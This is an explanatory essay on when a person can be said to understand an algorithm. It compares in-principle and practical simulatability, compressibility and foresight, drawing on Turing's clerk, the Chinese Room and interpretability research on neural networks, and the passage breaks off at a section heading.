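# When a person can be said to understand an algorithm: working through it by hand, or describing it briefly

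## The question and the algorithms used to test it

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions for getting from an input to an output, each definite enough that a person can follow it without using judgement. Long division is an algorithm, and so is a fixed procedure for sorting a hand of cards. People say they understand some algorithms and not others, but there is no agreed test for understanding one. This matters most in machine learning, where engineers routinely produce algorithms that work well but that nobody, including the engineers, claims to understand.

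A small network that recognises handwritten digits shows the difficulty. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) trained one that takes the 784 brightness values of a 28-by-28 picture, passes them through two layers of 32 units each and produces ten outputs, one for each digit. It picked the right digit for 96.7% of the test pictures. Apart from a few dozen added constants, the network consists of 26,432 numbers, which would fill about 66 pages at 400 to the page. Working through it by hand takes only school arithmetic: multiplication, addition and a simple rule that each unit applies to its total. A person who allowed ten seconds for each multiplication and the addition that goes with it would finish one picture in about 73 hours. This person could see every number in the network, but even after they reached the right digit, hardly anyone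 would say that they understood how the network tells a 3 from an 8.

Larger networks raise the same puzzle. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that researchers have every number and every elementary operation of such a network and can compute whatever they like about it. Yet the two write that neither they nor anyone they know feels that they grasp how the processing works. Secrecy does not always explain this, because some developers release the numbers of their large models to the public. The US telecommunications agency NTIA calls these open foundation models.

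### Vocabulary

A program is an algorithm written in a language a computer can run. The same algorithm can be written as many different programs, some long and some short.

A neural network is a program made of units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit adds up the signals that reach it, plus a constant, then applies a fixed rule to the total and passes the result on. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that multiplies the signal passing along it. The weights and constants together are the network's parameters, though people loosely call them all "the weights". Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe the architecture (how many units there are, how they connect and which rule they apply) as defining a set of possible networks with the same structure. Fixing the weights picks out one network from that set.

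Training is the search for good weights. It starts from initial values, usually random ones, and uses a formula called the loss function to measure how far the network's answers are from the correct ones on a set of examples. A learning algorithm then changes the weights slightly in a direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Afterwards the engineers test the network on examples that they kept out of the training. Inference is the use of the finished network on a new input, with the weights held fixed. The 73 hours of arithmetic above are one inference by hand. Nobody in this process writes down how to recognise a digit. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that developers design the training and need not understand the mechanisms it produces.

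Interpretability means both research that tries to make machine learning models understandable to people and the property that researchers hope to find or create in those models. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that the word had no formal technical meaning and that researchers called models interpretable for quite different reasons. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to identify the algorithm a trained neural network carries out.

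### Four algorithms

Proposed tests of understanding tend to agree on long division. They give different results for algorithms that are long but simple, or short but laborious, and four such algorithms show most of the differences between the tests.

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions. A medical one might begin with whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150, go on to a question about age or an earlier illness depending on the answer, and finish at a label such as "high risk". With three levels of questions, the tree has seven questions and eight end points and could be drawn on a postcard. Each patient's path includes only three of the questions. As levels are added, the tree grows much faster than the path through it. A full tree of twenty levels has 1,048,575 questions, but each path still includes only twenty. Lipton concluded from this gap that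 ease of working through a model might need two versions, one for the size of the model and one for the length of a single calculation.

A look-up table stores the answer to every possible input and computes nothing. Tic-tac-toe is small enough to have one. Each of the nine squares is blank or holds a cross or a nought, so there are 3^9 = 19,683 ways to fill the board (many of them impossible in real play), and the table has a row for each that lists a good move. Lillicrap and Kording count 255,168 possible games, but they also give three rules, far shorter than the table, that are enough to make a player unbeatable. For most tasks, nobody could build the table. One that covered every 28-by-28 picture whose pixels are each black or white would need 2^784 rows, a number with 237 digits, so tables of this kind appear only in arguments about understanding.

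Monte Carlo tree search chooses a move in a game by sampling many continuations and recording how they end. It builds a tree with the present position at its root and possible moves as branches. Each round starts at the root and moves down the tree, favouring moves that have done well so far or have hardly been tried. A common rule picks the move with the highest value of w/n + c√(ln N / n), where n is the number of times the search has tried the move, w is the number of wins that followed, N is the number of visits to the position before the move, and c is a constant that sets how much weight rarely tried moves receive. When the search reaches a position outside the tree, it adds that position, plays on to the end of the game (at random, in the simplest version) and credits the result to every position along the path. After some thousands of rounds, it plays the move it tried most often.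 This description fits on a page, but a person working by hand would need a very long time to choose one move. Stronger programs combine the search with a neural network. The best-known is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. *limits to legibility*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats AlphaGo's two parts separately and describes the tree search's reasoning as naturally legible because it is simply a sequence of board states.

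The fourth case is a neural network that classifies images. The digit network is a small example. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) trained somewhat larger networks to sort small colour photographs into ten classes such as aeroplane, bird and frog. His standard version has 127,318 parameters and classifies about 82% of its test pictures correctly. Most of its layers are convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights across the picture and reuse the same weights at every position. Hand calculation therefore takes much more work than the parameter count suggests. One photograph requires about 2.9 million multiplications, or roughly four years of full-time work at ten seconds each.

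Ahmed used these networks to find out what a reader can learn from the weights alone. The reader was Claude Opus 5.5, a large language model from Anthropic, which received every weight as text and could not run the network. It did well on local arithmetic and correctly inferred, for example, that one network's training had stopped after about three updates. Ahmed found no sign that it traced the calculation all the way through a network. It mistook a network trained on satellite photographs for one trained on animal pictures, and it labelled an output "frog" although the feature tied to that output responded most to trees. These were mostly single runs with one language model, so they don't establish a limit on what a better reader could do.

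Some lists of weights can be translated into a program that people can follow. Goworek and colleagues studied a network that plays the arcade game Breakout. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra had written the network's 20,486 weights directly, without any training, and about 4% of them were nonzero. Two language models, working separately and without running the network, translated it into ordinary program code that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The code predicts the column where the ball will come down and moves the paddle there, a plan anyone can follow. A network of the same architecture that had learned the game by training used nearly all of its weights, and the researchers say it is almost impossible to work out exactly what each part of such a network does. Both networks are fully visible and equally long when written out, so any account of understanding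 has to explain the difference between them in some other way.

### Five candidate answers

One could ask only whether a person with unlimited time and paper could carry out every step, which is in-principle simulatability. By an analysis that goes back to Alan Turing, every procedure a computer can run has this property, including all four algorithms above.

Lipton's definition of simulatability adds a time limit. A person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in "reasonable" time. He admitted that "reasonable" is subjective, but thought the limits of human cognition restrict it to a range of only several orders of magnitude.

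Practical simulatability is a stricter standard. It requires that a person who has studied an algorithm for a few hours can then operate it on blank paper, without consulting the original. A person might be able to do this with the page of rules for Monte Carlo tree search. They could not remember the digit network's 26,432 weights as a list, so they would need to have found something in the weights that is easier to remember.

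An algorithm is compressible if it has a description much shorter than the full listing of its steps or of its behaviour, whether or not a person could work through it by hand. The three rules for tic-tac-toe, for example, are much shorter than the table. The mathematical form of this idea is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object.

The remaining candidate is foresight, the ability to say what an algorithm will do without calculating it. For example, someone who knows how Monte Carlo tree search works can expect it, given enough rounds, to take a win one move away. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as controlling the network more precisely. Experimenters measure something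 close to foresight with forward simulation, a task in which people predict a model's output for a given input.

A reader first used the terms "simulatability" and "compressibility" to draw this contrast in a comment on a 2019 post by Matthew Barnett, who had proposed the blank-paper test. The reader argued that a person with time and scratch paper can carry out any program, so the natural dividing line is compressibility.

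### One decision, the whole model, the training recipe

People who disagree about whether someone understands a network are sometimes talking about different things. One may mean understanding a single decision, such as why the network answered 7 for a particular picture. In a decision tree, the explanation is a path of three questions and answers, and in a look-up table it is one row. Sharkey and colleagues trace one line of interpretability research to questions of this kind, and mechanistic interpretability to the question of how a model solves a general class of problems.

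That second question concerns the whole trained model, meaning its fixed set of weights and everything it does on every input. Understanding single decisions may not be enough to answer it. The same review describes a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. People would add and carry, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which express a quantity in terms of waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect. Anyone could have worked through a particular sum in the network step by step and checked the result without suspecting that the method involved waves.

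The third object is the training recipe, which consists of the code, the data and the random seed (the number that fixes the "random" initial weights) that together produce the trained model. Lillicrap and Kording observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights, and that students finish a course with a real understanding of the code. But the digit network learned from 60,000 pictures containing about 47 million brightness values, so its recipe written out in full is far longer than the network. Lillicrap and Kording remark that one could read all the pictures and labels aloud to another person, and the listener would still not meaningfully understand them as a whole.

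A person who knows the whole training procedure may still not know what happens when it runs. Stein and Raidl call this learning opacity and distinguish it from the opacity of the finished model. They argue that full access does not remove it, because training behaves like other complex systems: small differences in the initial weights can grow into large ones, each update depends on the results of earlier updates, and the course of training depends on the particular examples. Training can be more predictable for simpler models. Lipton notes that for linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, mathematicians can prove that training arrives at a single solution, even on data that nobody has yet seen. He knew of no such guarantee for deep neural networks.

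## What a person with paper can compute in principle

The modern definition of computation started from a description of a person at a desk. In *On Computable Numbers*, Turing (1936) set out to prove that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement in a standard system of logic, whether that statement has a proof. He first had to define "mechanical procedure" exactly, and in section 9 he defended his definition by describing what a human computer can do. "Computer" was then a job title for a clerk who calculated with pencil and paper. Turing conceded that any such defence must ultimately appeal to intuition.

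### Turing's clerk

Turing begins with the paper, which is divided into squares like a child's arithmetic book. Children use both directions of the page to write one number under another, but he thought this was never essential, so he gave the clerk a single strip of squares, the tape. The clerk has a finite stock of symbols to write in the squares, because in an infinite stock some symbols would look too alike to tell apart. In a footnote, Turing measures the distance between two symbols by how much ink would have to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. The restriction limits the clerk little, because he can write a string of symbols, such as 17, instead of a new one.

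Turing also supposes a bound, B, on the number of squares the clerk can observe at one moment. To see more, the clerk has to look several times. Turing notes, for example, that nobody can see at a glance that two long rows of nines differ in length by a single digit.

What the clerk does next depends only on the symbols he is looking at and on what Turing calls his state of mind. When he is adding, for example, his state of mind includes the fact that he is carrying a 1. Turing assumes that the number of states of mind is finite, again because if there were infinitely many, some would be so alike that the clerk would confuse them. A clerk who has too much to keep in mind can write some of it on the tape.

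Turing then divides the work into operations so small that it is hard to imagine dividing them further. In one operation, the clerk either changes a single symbol or moves his attention to a square within a fixed distance, L, of one he was already observing. His state of mind may change as he does so. He cannot jump straight to a distant square by its label, because checking a long label takes a series of small operations too. Turing gives the example of a very long mathematical paper that refers its readers to Theorem 157767733443477. To be sure of having the right theorem, a reader would have to compare its number with the one cited, figure by figure, perhaps ticking the figures off in pencil.

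A finite table can now cover everything the clerk might do. For each state of mind and each group of visible symbols, it gives the symbol to write, the square to look at and the next state of mind. A machine can follow such a table. In *The External Tape Hypothesis*, Wells describes the standard form of this machine, the Turing machine, as a control with a finite number of internal states and a tape of potentially unlimited length, which the control reads one square at a time.

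For example, a clerk might follow a small table of rules for a row of Xs and Os, starting at the right-hand end. If the square holds an X, he writes O and moves one square to the left. If it holds an O or is blank, he writes X and stops. These rules turn XOXX into XXOO. The clerk could follow them repeatedly without learning that X stands for 1 and O for 0, and that he is adding one to a binary number, in this case changing 11 to 12.

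"State of mind" is a vague expression, and Turing offered a second version of the argument that avoids it. In this version, the clerk does one step at a sitting, writes a note explaining how to continue, then goes away and forgets all about it. When he returns, the note must enable him to do one more step and write the next note. The tape and the note together therefore determine the rest of the calculation, and the clerk doesn't have to remember anything between steps.

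Human limits are therefore part of the definition. Near the start of the paper, Turing justifies the definition by the limits of human memory. His clerk can see only a limited number of squares, distinguish a limited number of symbols and be in a limited number of states of mind, but he has unlimited time and paper. He also doesn't need to know what the calculation is for. He can forget its purpose, or never have known it, and still carry on correctly from his note.

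### Why every algorithm passes

In the comments on *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, the post that proposed the blank-paper test, Matthew Barnett accepted his reader's point that every algorithm is simulatable in principle, and answered that he had meant something more practical. Set out in steps and with one further premise, the reader's argument leads to a conclusion about understanding:

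1. Every algorithm that people can write in a standard programming language can run on a Turing machine.
2. A person with enough paper and time can do whatever a Turing machine does.
3. So a person with enough paper and time can carry out every such algorithm.
4. There are some such algorithms that nobody understands.
5. So being able, in principle, to carry out an algorithm is not enough for understanding it.

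The claim about programming languages is the safest of these. It is supported by the Church–Turing thesis, which Šekrst and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, state as the claim that anything computable is computable by a Turing machine. Nobody can prove the thesis, because it connects a formal definition with an informal idea, but they note that every new model of computation since the 1930s has turned out to be equivalent to Turing's. For a particular programming language, the thesis isn't needed, because one can show how to translate each instruction into moves of a Turing machine. A person can also work through programs that use random numbers, such as Monte Carlo tree search, by throwing dice. Programs that must respond in time are more awkward. A person could work out by hand how hard a car should brake, but not soon enough to prevent a crash.

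A clerk can do whatever a Turing machine can, because Turing built the machine out of the clerk's own moves: reading a symbol, looking up a rule, writing, and shifting along the tape. The converse, that a machine can do whatever a clerk can, is harder to see. Turing had to show this, so he analysed the clerk closely.

If being able to work out an algorithm's answers by hand were enough to understand it, people would understand every algorithm. Anyone can in principle work out the digit network's answer to any picture. By that standard, people also understand the Breakout network that learned by training just as well as the one that GPT-6 Astra wrote. In-principle simulatability doesn't distinguish between the two, so anyone who equates it with understanding needs another word for the difference.

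### The sums by hand

A person can do whatever a Turing machine does only if they live long enough to finish and make no mistakes. As computations get longer, real clerks soon fail to meet either condition.

A digit classifier with 784 inputs, one layer of 100 units and ten outputs connects every input to each of the 100 units, and each unit to every output. One picture therefore takes 784 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 79,400 multiplications, each followed by an addition. At ten seconds for each multiply-and-add, a clerk would need 794,000 seconds, or about 28 eight-hour days. Ten seconds is fast for numbers of several digits, and at a minute each the work would take 165 days. The clerk would also rely on knowing the products of single digits by heart. Šekrst and Skansi describe this as using a small look-up table, since a child who multiplies 771 by 81 remembers 7 times 8 rather than working it out.

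GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters. It produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and each token takes roughly one multiply-and-add per parameter. A clerk who spent ten seconds on each multiply-and-add would need about 39 years without a break to produce a single token, or about 118 years working eight hours a day with no holidays. These estimates leave out the work of processing the text before the token.

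The note of instructions lets the calculation continue when a clerk dies, as well as when he forgets. If the next step depends only on the tape and the note, a successor can take over. The calculation will be correct, but no single person will have carried it out. The clerk who finally writes down GPT-2's token may have seen only a small part of the work, and it would be strange to credit either him or the whole line of clerks with understanding the model on that basis.

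Mistakes do more damage, because one wrong figure can spoil every result that depends on it. Suppose the clerk makes independent slips, on average one in every thousand steps. His chance of getting all 79,400 steps of the small network right is 0.999^79,400, or about e^−79, which is less than one in 10^34. A slip in the last decimal place would often leave the network's choice of digit unchanged, so he might still give the right answer. But he would not have carried out the algorithm exactly, and he could not tell whether his answer matched the network's.

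Double-checking takes surprisingly little work by comparison. If the clerk does every step twice and repeats any step where the two results differ, the work takes about 55 days, twice as long as before. A mistake survives only if he slips on both attempts and gets the same wrong number. The chance of two slips at a given step is one in a million. Even if two slips always agreed, the chance of a flawless run would be about e^−0.08, or 92%. Doing everything three times takes 83 days and raises that chance above 99.99%. With N steps, a slip rate of p and k attempts at each step, the chance of an undetected mistake is at most about N × p^k, so the number of attempts needed grows only with the logarithm of N. Four attempts at each step would be enough for one GPT-2 token, but would take about 157 years without a break.

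This assumes that the attempts are independent. A clerk who has misread a 1 as a 7 may well misread it again, so it would be better to have someone else check. The argument therefore holds even though people die and make mistakes, but only if the "person" in it is either an ideal clerk or a long succession of careful ones.

### The Chinese Room

Philosophers know Turing's clerk best from Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), which responded to programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The story leaves out whether he ate the hamburger, but a program with stored information about restaurants can answer that he did not. Some researchers held that such a program literally understands the story.

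Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. Unknown to him, the batches are background information, a story and some questions about it, and the symbols he hands back are answers. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer running those rules as a program would do, but he doesn't understand a word of the story. Searle concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

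The systems reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, is that the understanding belongs to the whole system, which includes the man, the ledger of rules, the scratch paper, the pencils and the stores of symbols. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and even work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that the man now contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle objected that the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He accused his critics of assuming what they had to prove, namely that a system that gives the right answers must understand them.

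According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle's narrow conclusion is that programming a computer could not produce real understanding of language, and his broader one is that human minds are not computational systems. Both remain in dispute, but we can decide whether a person understands an algorithm without settling either. Searle asked whether the man in the room understands Chinese by following the rules, but one can also ask whether he understands the program. He understands each rule, since the rules are in English. But he doesn't know that the symbols are questions about restaurants, so he couldn't tell anyone what the program does or adapt it to stories about hospitals.

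Even if the systems reply is correct, and the understanding belongs to the man, the ledger and the paper together, the man still can't explain the program to anyone. Memorising the ledger, if human memory allowed it, would save him from looking things up, but he would know no more about the program's purpose.

The required size of the ledger depends on how the room works. In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, van Emden and Vellino simplify the thought experiment by replacing the rules with a library that holds a ready reply to every possible message. They allow 50 words for the message and the state of the conversation together, and a vocabulary of only 1,024 (2^10) words, which gives 1,024^50 = 2^500 entries. Most of these entries would be nonsense, so van Emden and Vellino allow for redundancy, the extent to which grammar, meaning and context make text predictable. Based on Claude Shannon's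 work on information, they use 75% as a safe upper bound for redundancy and conclude that the library shrinks to a quarter of its size, or 2^498 entries.

This last step is a slip. Redundancy of 75% means that one can compress 500 bits of text to about 125 bits. The exponent shrinks to a quarter, not the number of entries, which leaves about 2^125 typical entries, or 4 × 10^37. Van Emden and Vellino write that their library would have many times more entries than the universe has elementary particles. That is true of 2^498 but not of 2^125, since the usual estimate is around 10^80 particles. Their conclusion survives, because nobody could build even the smaller library. If each entry took up a card weighing one gram, the cards would weigh as much as 21,000 suns. An allowance of 200 words in place of 50 would also bring the number of typical entries back up to 2^500. (For some chess endgames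 the table is small enough to build, and programmers have built it.)

The count applies only to a room that works by look-up, whereas Searle's critics, as he describes them, imagine a man who does calculations on scratch paper. But it shows how easy it is to overlook the resources a computation needs in a thought experiment. Šekrst and Skansi repeat the computer scientist Ian Parberry's point that computation requires resources in every possible world. The man in a look-up room would have to search a table that grows exponentially with the length of the messages, so his replies would take too long for anyone outside to mistake him for a Chinese speaker.

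Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, describes a reply that some critics have made to Searle. They grant that a giant look-up table would understand nothing, but add that it couldn't fit in the observable universe. They argue that a compact, efficient program that gave the same answers would need something that explains its efficiency, such as representations of abstract concepts and an ability to reason. Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting, but he is reluctant to conclude that a program's size decides whether it has a mind.

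### Universal explainers and the cost of computing

The physicist David Deutsch claims in *The Beginning of Infinity* that people are universal explainers, who can explain anything that has an explanation. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In a reply quoted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, Deutsch says that if brains lack only speed and memory, people can make up for it with computers, as they have done for centuries with pencil and paper.

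If Deutsch is right, people can grasp whatever explanation there is of how a trained network recognises digits. But it doesn't follow that they would get the explanation by carrying out the network's steps. Turing's clerk can carry out any algorithm while forgetting everything between one step and the next, and so can a laptop with enough storage. The ability to carry out any algorithm therefore can't be what makes someone an explainer, and Deutsch also credits people with the ability to create explanations. Pencil and paper give a person more memory, but it is far from obvious that they make the person better at creating explanations.

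A comment on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* makes a similar objection with the Ackermann function, whose definition takes three short lines but whose values grow extraordinarily fast. The value for the inputs 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits. The commenter says that with an endless notebook and unlimited time he could probably compute the value for 5 and 5, but that this has little to do with understanding the result, which would mean fitting it into some picture of the world. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* points to quantum mechanics. Physicists use it to predict experiments with extraordinary accuracy, but on this view they accepted it because it works, not because it makes sense to them.

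Another objection is that universality ignores how much time and memory a computation takes. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) compares Deutsch's position to the claim that all computers are equally capable because each could run any program if it had unlimited memory. Real computers differ enormously in speed and memory, and the paper argues that people do too.

Aaronson argues, though not in response to Deutsch, that the time and memory a computation takes matter in philosophy. He writes that almost every problem people want to solve is computable in Turing's sense, so the real question is which problems they can solve with a feasible amount of time and memory. Even human conversation is computable in principle. Aaronson supposes that two people exchange at most 10^20 bits before one is satisfied that the other is conscious. A table listing every possible conversation up to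 that length, with the next reply for each, would be far too big for the universe, but it would be finite and therefore computable.

Complexity theory, Aaronson's field, studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, n. Researchers call an algorithm efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and inefficient if it grows exponentially. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n^2 steps. Aaronson takes an example of exponential growth from a 1956 letter by the logician Kurt Gödel. To find out whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols, a computer could try all 2^n strings of n bits. For n = 1,000, the universe would have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the search ended. Aaronson compares the difference between efficient and exponential algorithms to the difference between reading a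 400-page book and reading every possible book of that length.

Aaronson also gives a case where having a procedure is clearly not the same as knowing the answer. When he wrote, the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1, whose digits would fill about 30,000 pages. There is exactly one next prime after it, and one can write a program that is certain to find it within a number of steps that can be stated in advance. Yet nobody would say that they know this prime. He explains this by the fact that mathematicians have a fast method for writing out the digits of 2^k − 1, but no comparably fast method that provably gives the next prime.

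Cases like this lead him to suggest that much of what people call knowledge is having a good algorithm. Someone who knows Spanish or the rules of bridge can answer a large range of questions in a reasonable amount of time. The time limit explains why a person may know that 43 × 37 = 1,591 when asked to check it, but not know the prime factors of 1,591 when asked to find them, even though those factors are 43 and 37.

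In a footnote, Aaronson asks whether pencil and paper should count as part of a person's own ability if a computer doesn't. This question is a problem for both Deutsch's reply to Rees and in-principle simulatability. A clerk who follows rules without knowing their purpose uses paper much as other people use a laptop. If we allow the paper, it is hard to say why we shouldn't allow the laptop, and then anyone who can press a key and read the network's answer passes the test.

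Aaronson's distinction between efficient and inefficient algorithms rules out the giant look-up table but not the digit network. The number of steps such a network takes for one picture is proportional to its number of weights, which complexity theorists would call very efficient. The same goes for GPT-2 small, even though a clerk would need 39 years for each token, because the theory is about how the number of steps grows, not how long they take a person. A time limit that separated the algorithms people can follow from the rest would have to be in hours of a person's work.

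## Carrying out an algorithm in limited time

Lipton put a loose limit of this kind into his definition of simulatability. He wrote that a model is transparent in the strictest sense if a person can contemplate all of it at once. He then gave a slightly different definition, that a person can step through every calculation in reasonable time. The two differ because a person can do 500 multiplications in an afternoon while keeping only a few in mind at once.

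### Three kinds of transparency

Lipton distinguished simulatability, which concerns a whole model, from decomposability, which concerns its parts. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Every question in a medical decision tree has a plain meaning, and the weights of a linear model seem to show how strongly each input is associated with the outcome. A model is not decomposable if its inputs mean nothing to a reader, as with anonymous columns of figures or elaborate combinations of the original measurements. Lipton warned that the weights of a linear model can be fragile even when the inputs are familiar. For example, vaccination may appear to be associated with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immune systems.

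In Lipton's terms, algorithmic transparency is a property of the learning algorithm, not of the trained model. It includes guarantees, such as a proof that training a linear model arrives at a single solution.

A model can have some of these properties and lack others. Anyone could work out a prediction from a linear model with ten unnamed inputs in about two minutes, and mathematicians can prove how its training will end, but nobody could say what its weights represent. Lipton thought that engineers often have to choose between these properties, because a linear model may need heavily engineered inputs to predict as well as a neural network does from nearly raw data. He noted that people have none of the three properties. Nobody can step through the calculations in a colleague's brain, and the colleague's explanation of a decision may differ from how they made it.

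### The size of a model and the length of a calculation

Lipton's two suggested versions of simulatability, one based on a model's size and the other on the length of a calculation, also differ for trees whose paths vary in length. Suppose a tree has 100 yes-or-no questions in a row, and each question classifies half of the patients who reach it. Learning the whole tree means learning all 100 questions. Classifying a patient takes only about two questions on average, though a very unusual patient might require all 100.

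A linear model has no gap between the length of its description and the work needed to carry it out, since every prediction uses every weight. A look-up table has the widest possible gap, because each answer uses only one row, however many rows the table has. Monte Carlo tree search, by contrast, has rules that fit on a page but needs thousands of rounds of simulation to choose a single move.

Lipton concluded that no family of models is interpretable by nature. A linear model with very many inputs, an unwieldy rule list (a sequence of if-then rules) or a deep decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. For example, a linear model with 1,000 inputs takes 1,000 multiplications per prediction, which would take a person nearly three hours at ten seconds each. A network with four inputs, one layer of three units and a single output takes 15 multiplications, or two and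 a half minutes, plus a moment to apply each unit's rule.

Lipton allowed "reasonable" time to vary by several orders of magnitude. At ten seconds a step, a person can do six steps in a minute, 2,880 in an eight-hour day and 720,000 in a working year of 250 days, so a minute and a year differ by about five orders of magnitude. GPT-2 small, at 118 working years per token, is too slow by any of these limits. The digit network takes 73 hours, or about nine working days, so it fails if the limit is a day but passes if the limit is a month, even though hardly anyone would claim to understand it. Lipton advised anyone who calls a model interpretable to fix a specific definition first, and in this case they would have to name a number of hours.

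### Barnett's objection

A time limit also excludes some algorithms that people understand. Barnett made this objection in *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, using Monte Carlo tree search as his example. Suppose a program simulates 10,000 rounds of 50 moves each before it chooses a move. A person who took ten seconds over each of these 500,000 moves would need about 174 eight-hour days to choose one move in the real game. So the search isn't simulatable in Lipton's sense, yet people who have read the page of rules would say they know how it works.

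Barnett went further and claimed that a simulatable model can be no better than people. If a person could step through a strong game-playing program in reasonable time, they could play as well as the program by copying its calculations. Lipton raised a related worry that some arguments against "black boxes" (models whose workings people can't grasp) seem to exclude any model that could match or surpass people at complex tasks.

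One of Barnett's readers disagreed, arguing that training might in theory discover a radically simple method that nobody had thought of but that people could easily follow. Such a model would be both superhuman and simulatable, though the reader added that deep learning doesn't work this way.

Nim has a method like this. Two players take turns removing any number of objects from one heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. The method is to write the size of each heap in binary and move so that every column of digits contains an even number of 1s. If the heaps are 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), the right move is to take two objects from the heap of 3, which leaves 001, 100 and 101. A player who has made one such move can make another at every later turn and so win. With small heaps, each move takes less than a minute to work out, but few people would find the method by playing.

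Barnett's general claim is therefore true only in a weak sense. People who carry out a method play at the method's level, which may be far above their own level before they learned it. His narrower objection still holds, because one algorithm that people understand but can't carry out in time is enough to refute the time limit as a test of understanding.

### The blank-paper test

Barnett's remedy was to distinguish two properties. A model has what he called decision simulatability if a person could step through what it does and arrive at the same output for any input. For theory simulatability, which he later suggested calling practical simulatability, the person may take as much time and paper as they need for the calculation, but they have to do it from memory. The test has four steps:

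1. A person studies the algorithm for a few hours.
2. Someone takes the source away.
3. The person receives a pen, blank paper and some new inputs.
4. They work out the outputs, however long it takes.

Unlike Turing's clerk, the person cannot keep looking at the rules. Barnett wanted to rule out memorising large matrices of weights, so that the person would have to find out how the network makes its decisions.

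He left several details open, including how long the person may study. His post allows a few hours, but in the comments he says one hour. Memorising the digit network's 26,432 weights in four hours would mean learning nearly two per second. Memorising them in a year is less obviously impossible, but someone who did so would understand the network no better than before. *An Analogy for Interpretability*, an essay on what makes a system interpretable, describes a person who memorises all the weights of GPT-2 and offers the intuition that this person has not interpreted the model. The blank-paper test gives the same result only because people are bad at memorising numbers.

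It is also unclear how accurate the person has to be. Barnett wrote that someone who had studied a network's weights for an hour could not "classify images well". But people can classify pictures of digits just by looking at them. Anyone who labelled every test picture correctly would agree with the digit network on 96.7% of them, because the network is right that often. Giving the person only the 784 brightness values wouldn't help, because they could shade in the squares on paper. It would be better to score their agreement with the network on the pictures it gets wrong. In Monte Carlo tree search, two runs of the same program can choose different moves because their random continuations differ, so the person can only be expected to follow the same procedure, not to match the program's moves.

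The result also depends on who takes the test. A programmer who already knows about game trees has less to learn than a beginner. Some systems may be too big for any one person. In the comments on *an analytic perspective on ai alignment*, which proposes that developers should understand AI systems before deploying them, one commenter with extensive training in computer science admits to not understanding the mechanisms of a laptop. Engineers designed laptops to be understandable, and the commenter thinks that civilisation as a whole does understand them. Someone in the same discussion doubts that anybody knows how a laptop starts up, down to the individual logic gates. One person would surely fail a blank-paper test on this, but a large team of specialists, each remembering one part, might pass.

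Despite these gaps, the results for the four main cases are fairly clear. Monte Carlo tree search passes, since a person can study it for an hour and then use it to play games. A tree of seven questions also passes. A medical tree of twenty levels fails, because nobody could remember more than a million unrelated questions and how they connect. The digit network fails for the same reason. Limiting the time per calculation instead would reverse two of these results. The medical tree would pass, because each patient needs only twenty questions, and Monte Carlo tree search would fail.

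But not every large tree fails the blank-paper test. To find a number between 1 and 1,048,576, a person can ask whether it is in the upper half of the range, then whether it is in the upper half of what remains, and so on. Written out, this is a tree of twenty levels with 1,048,575 questions, as many as the medical tree, but a person can remember it as a single rule. Some networks are similar. Few people could get far in a few hours with the 20,486 weights of the Breakout network that GPT-6 Astra wrote, but someone who studied two language models' translation of the network into program code might well pass. So whether a person passes also depends on the form in which they receive the algorithm.

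*An Analogy for Interpretability* casts some doubt on the result for tree search. The essay describes a program that perfectly plays any finite game in which two players take turns and nothing is hidden. The program lists every possible course of the game, then works backwards from the final positions, choosing the best outcome for the player whose turn it is at each earlier position. No computer could do this for chess, which has 20 possible first moves, 400 sequences of two moves and 8,902 of three. Almost anybody can understand the description, but an opponent who had read it could still be surprised by a particular move and would not see why the program made it, because, according to the essay, they would have to fit the whole tree in their head.

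Similarly, a person who passes the blank-paper test on Monte Carlo tree search knows the rule and, after 174 days, could give the move it leads to. That counts as understanding how the program chooses its moves, which was all Barnett's example needed, but they may have no quick explanation of why one move is better than another.

### Trees, networks and compressibility in the comments

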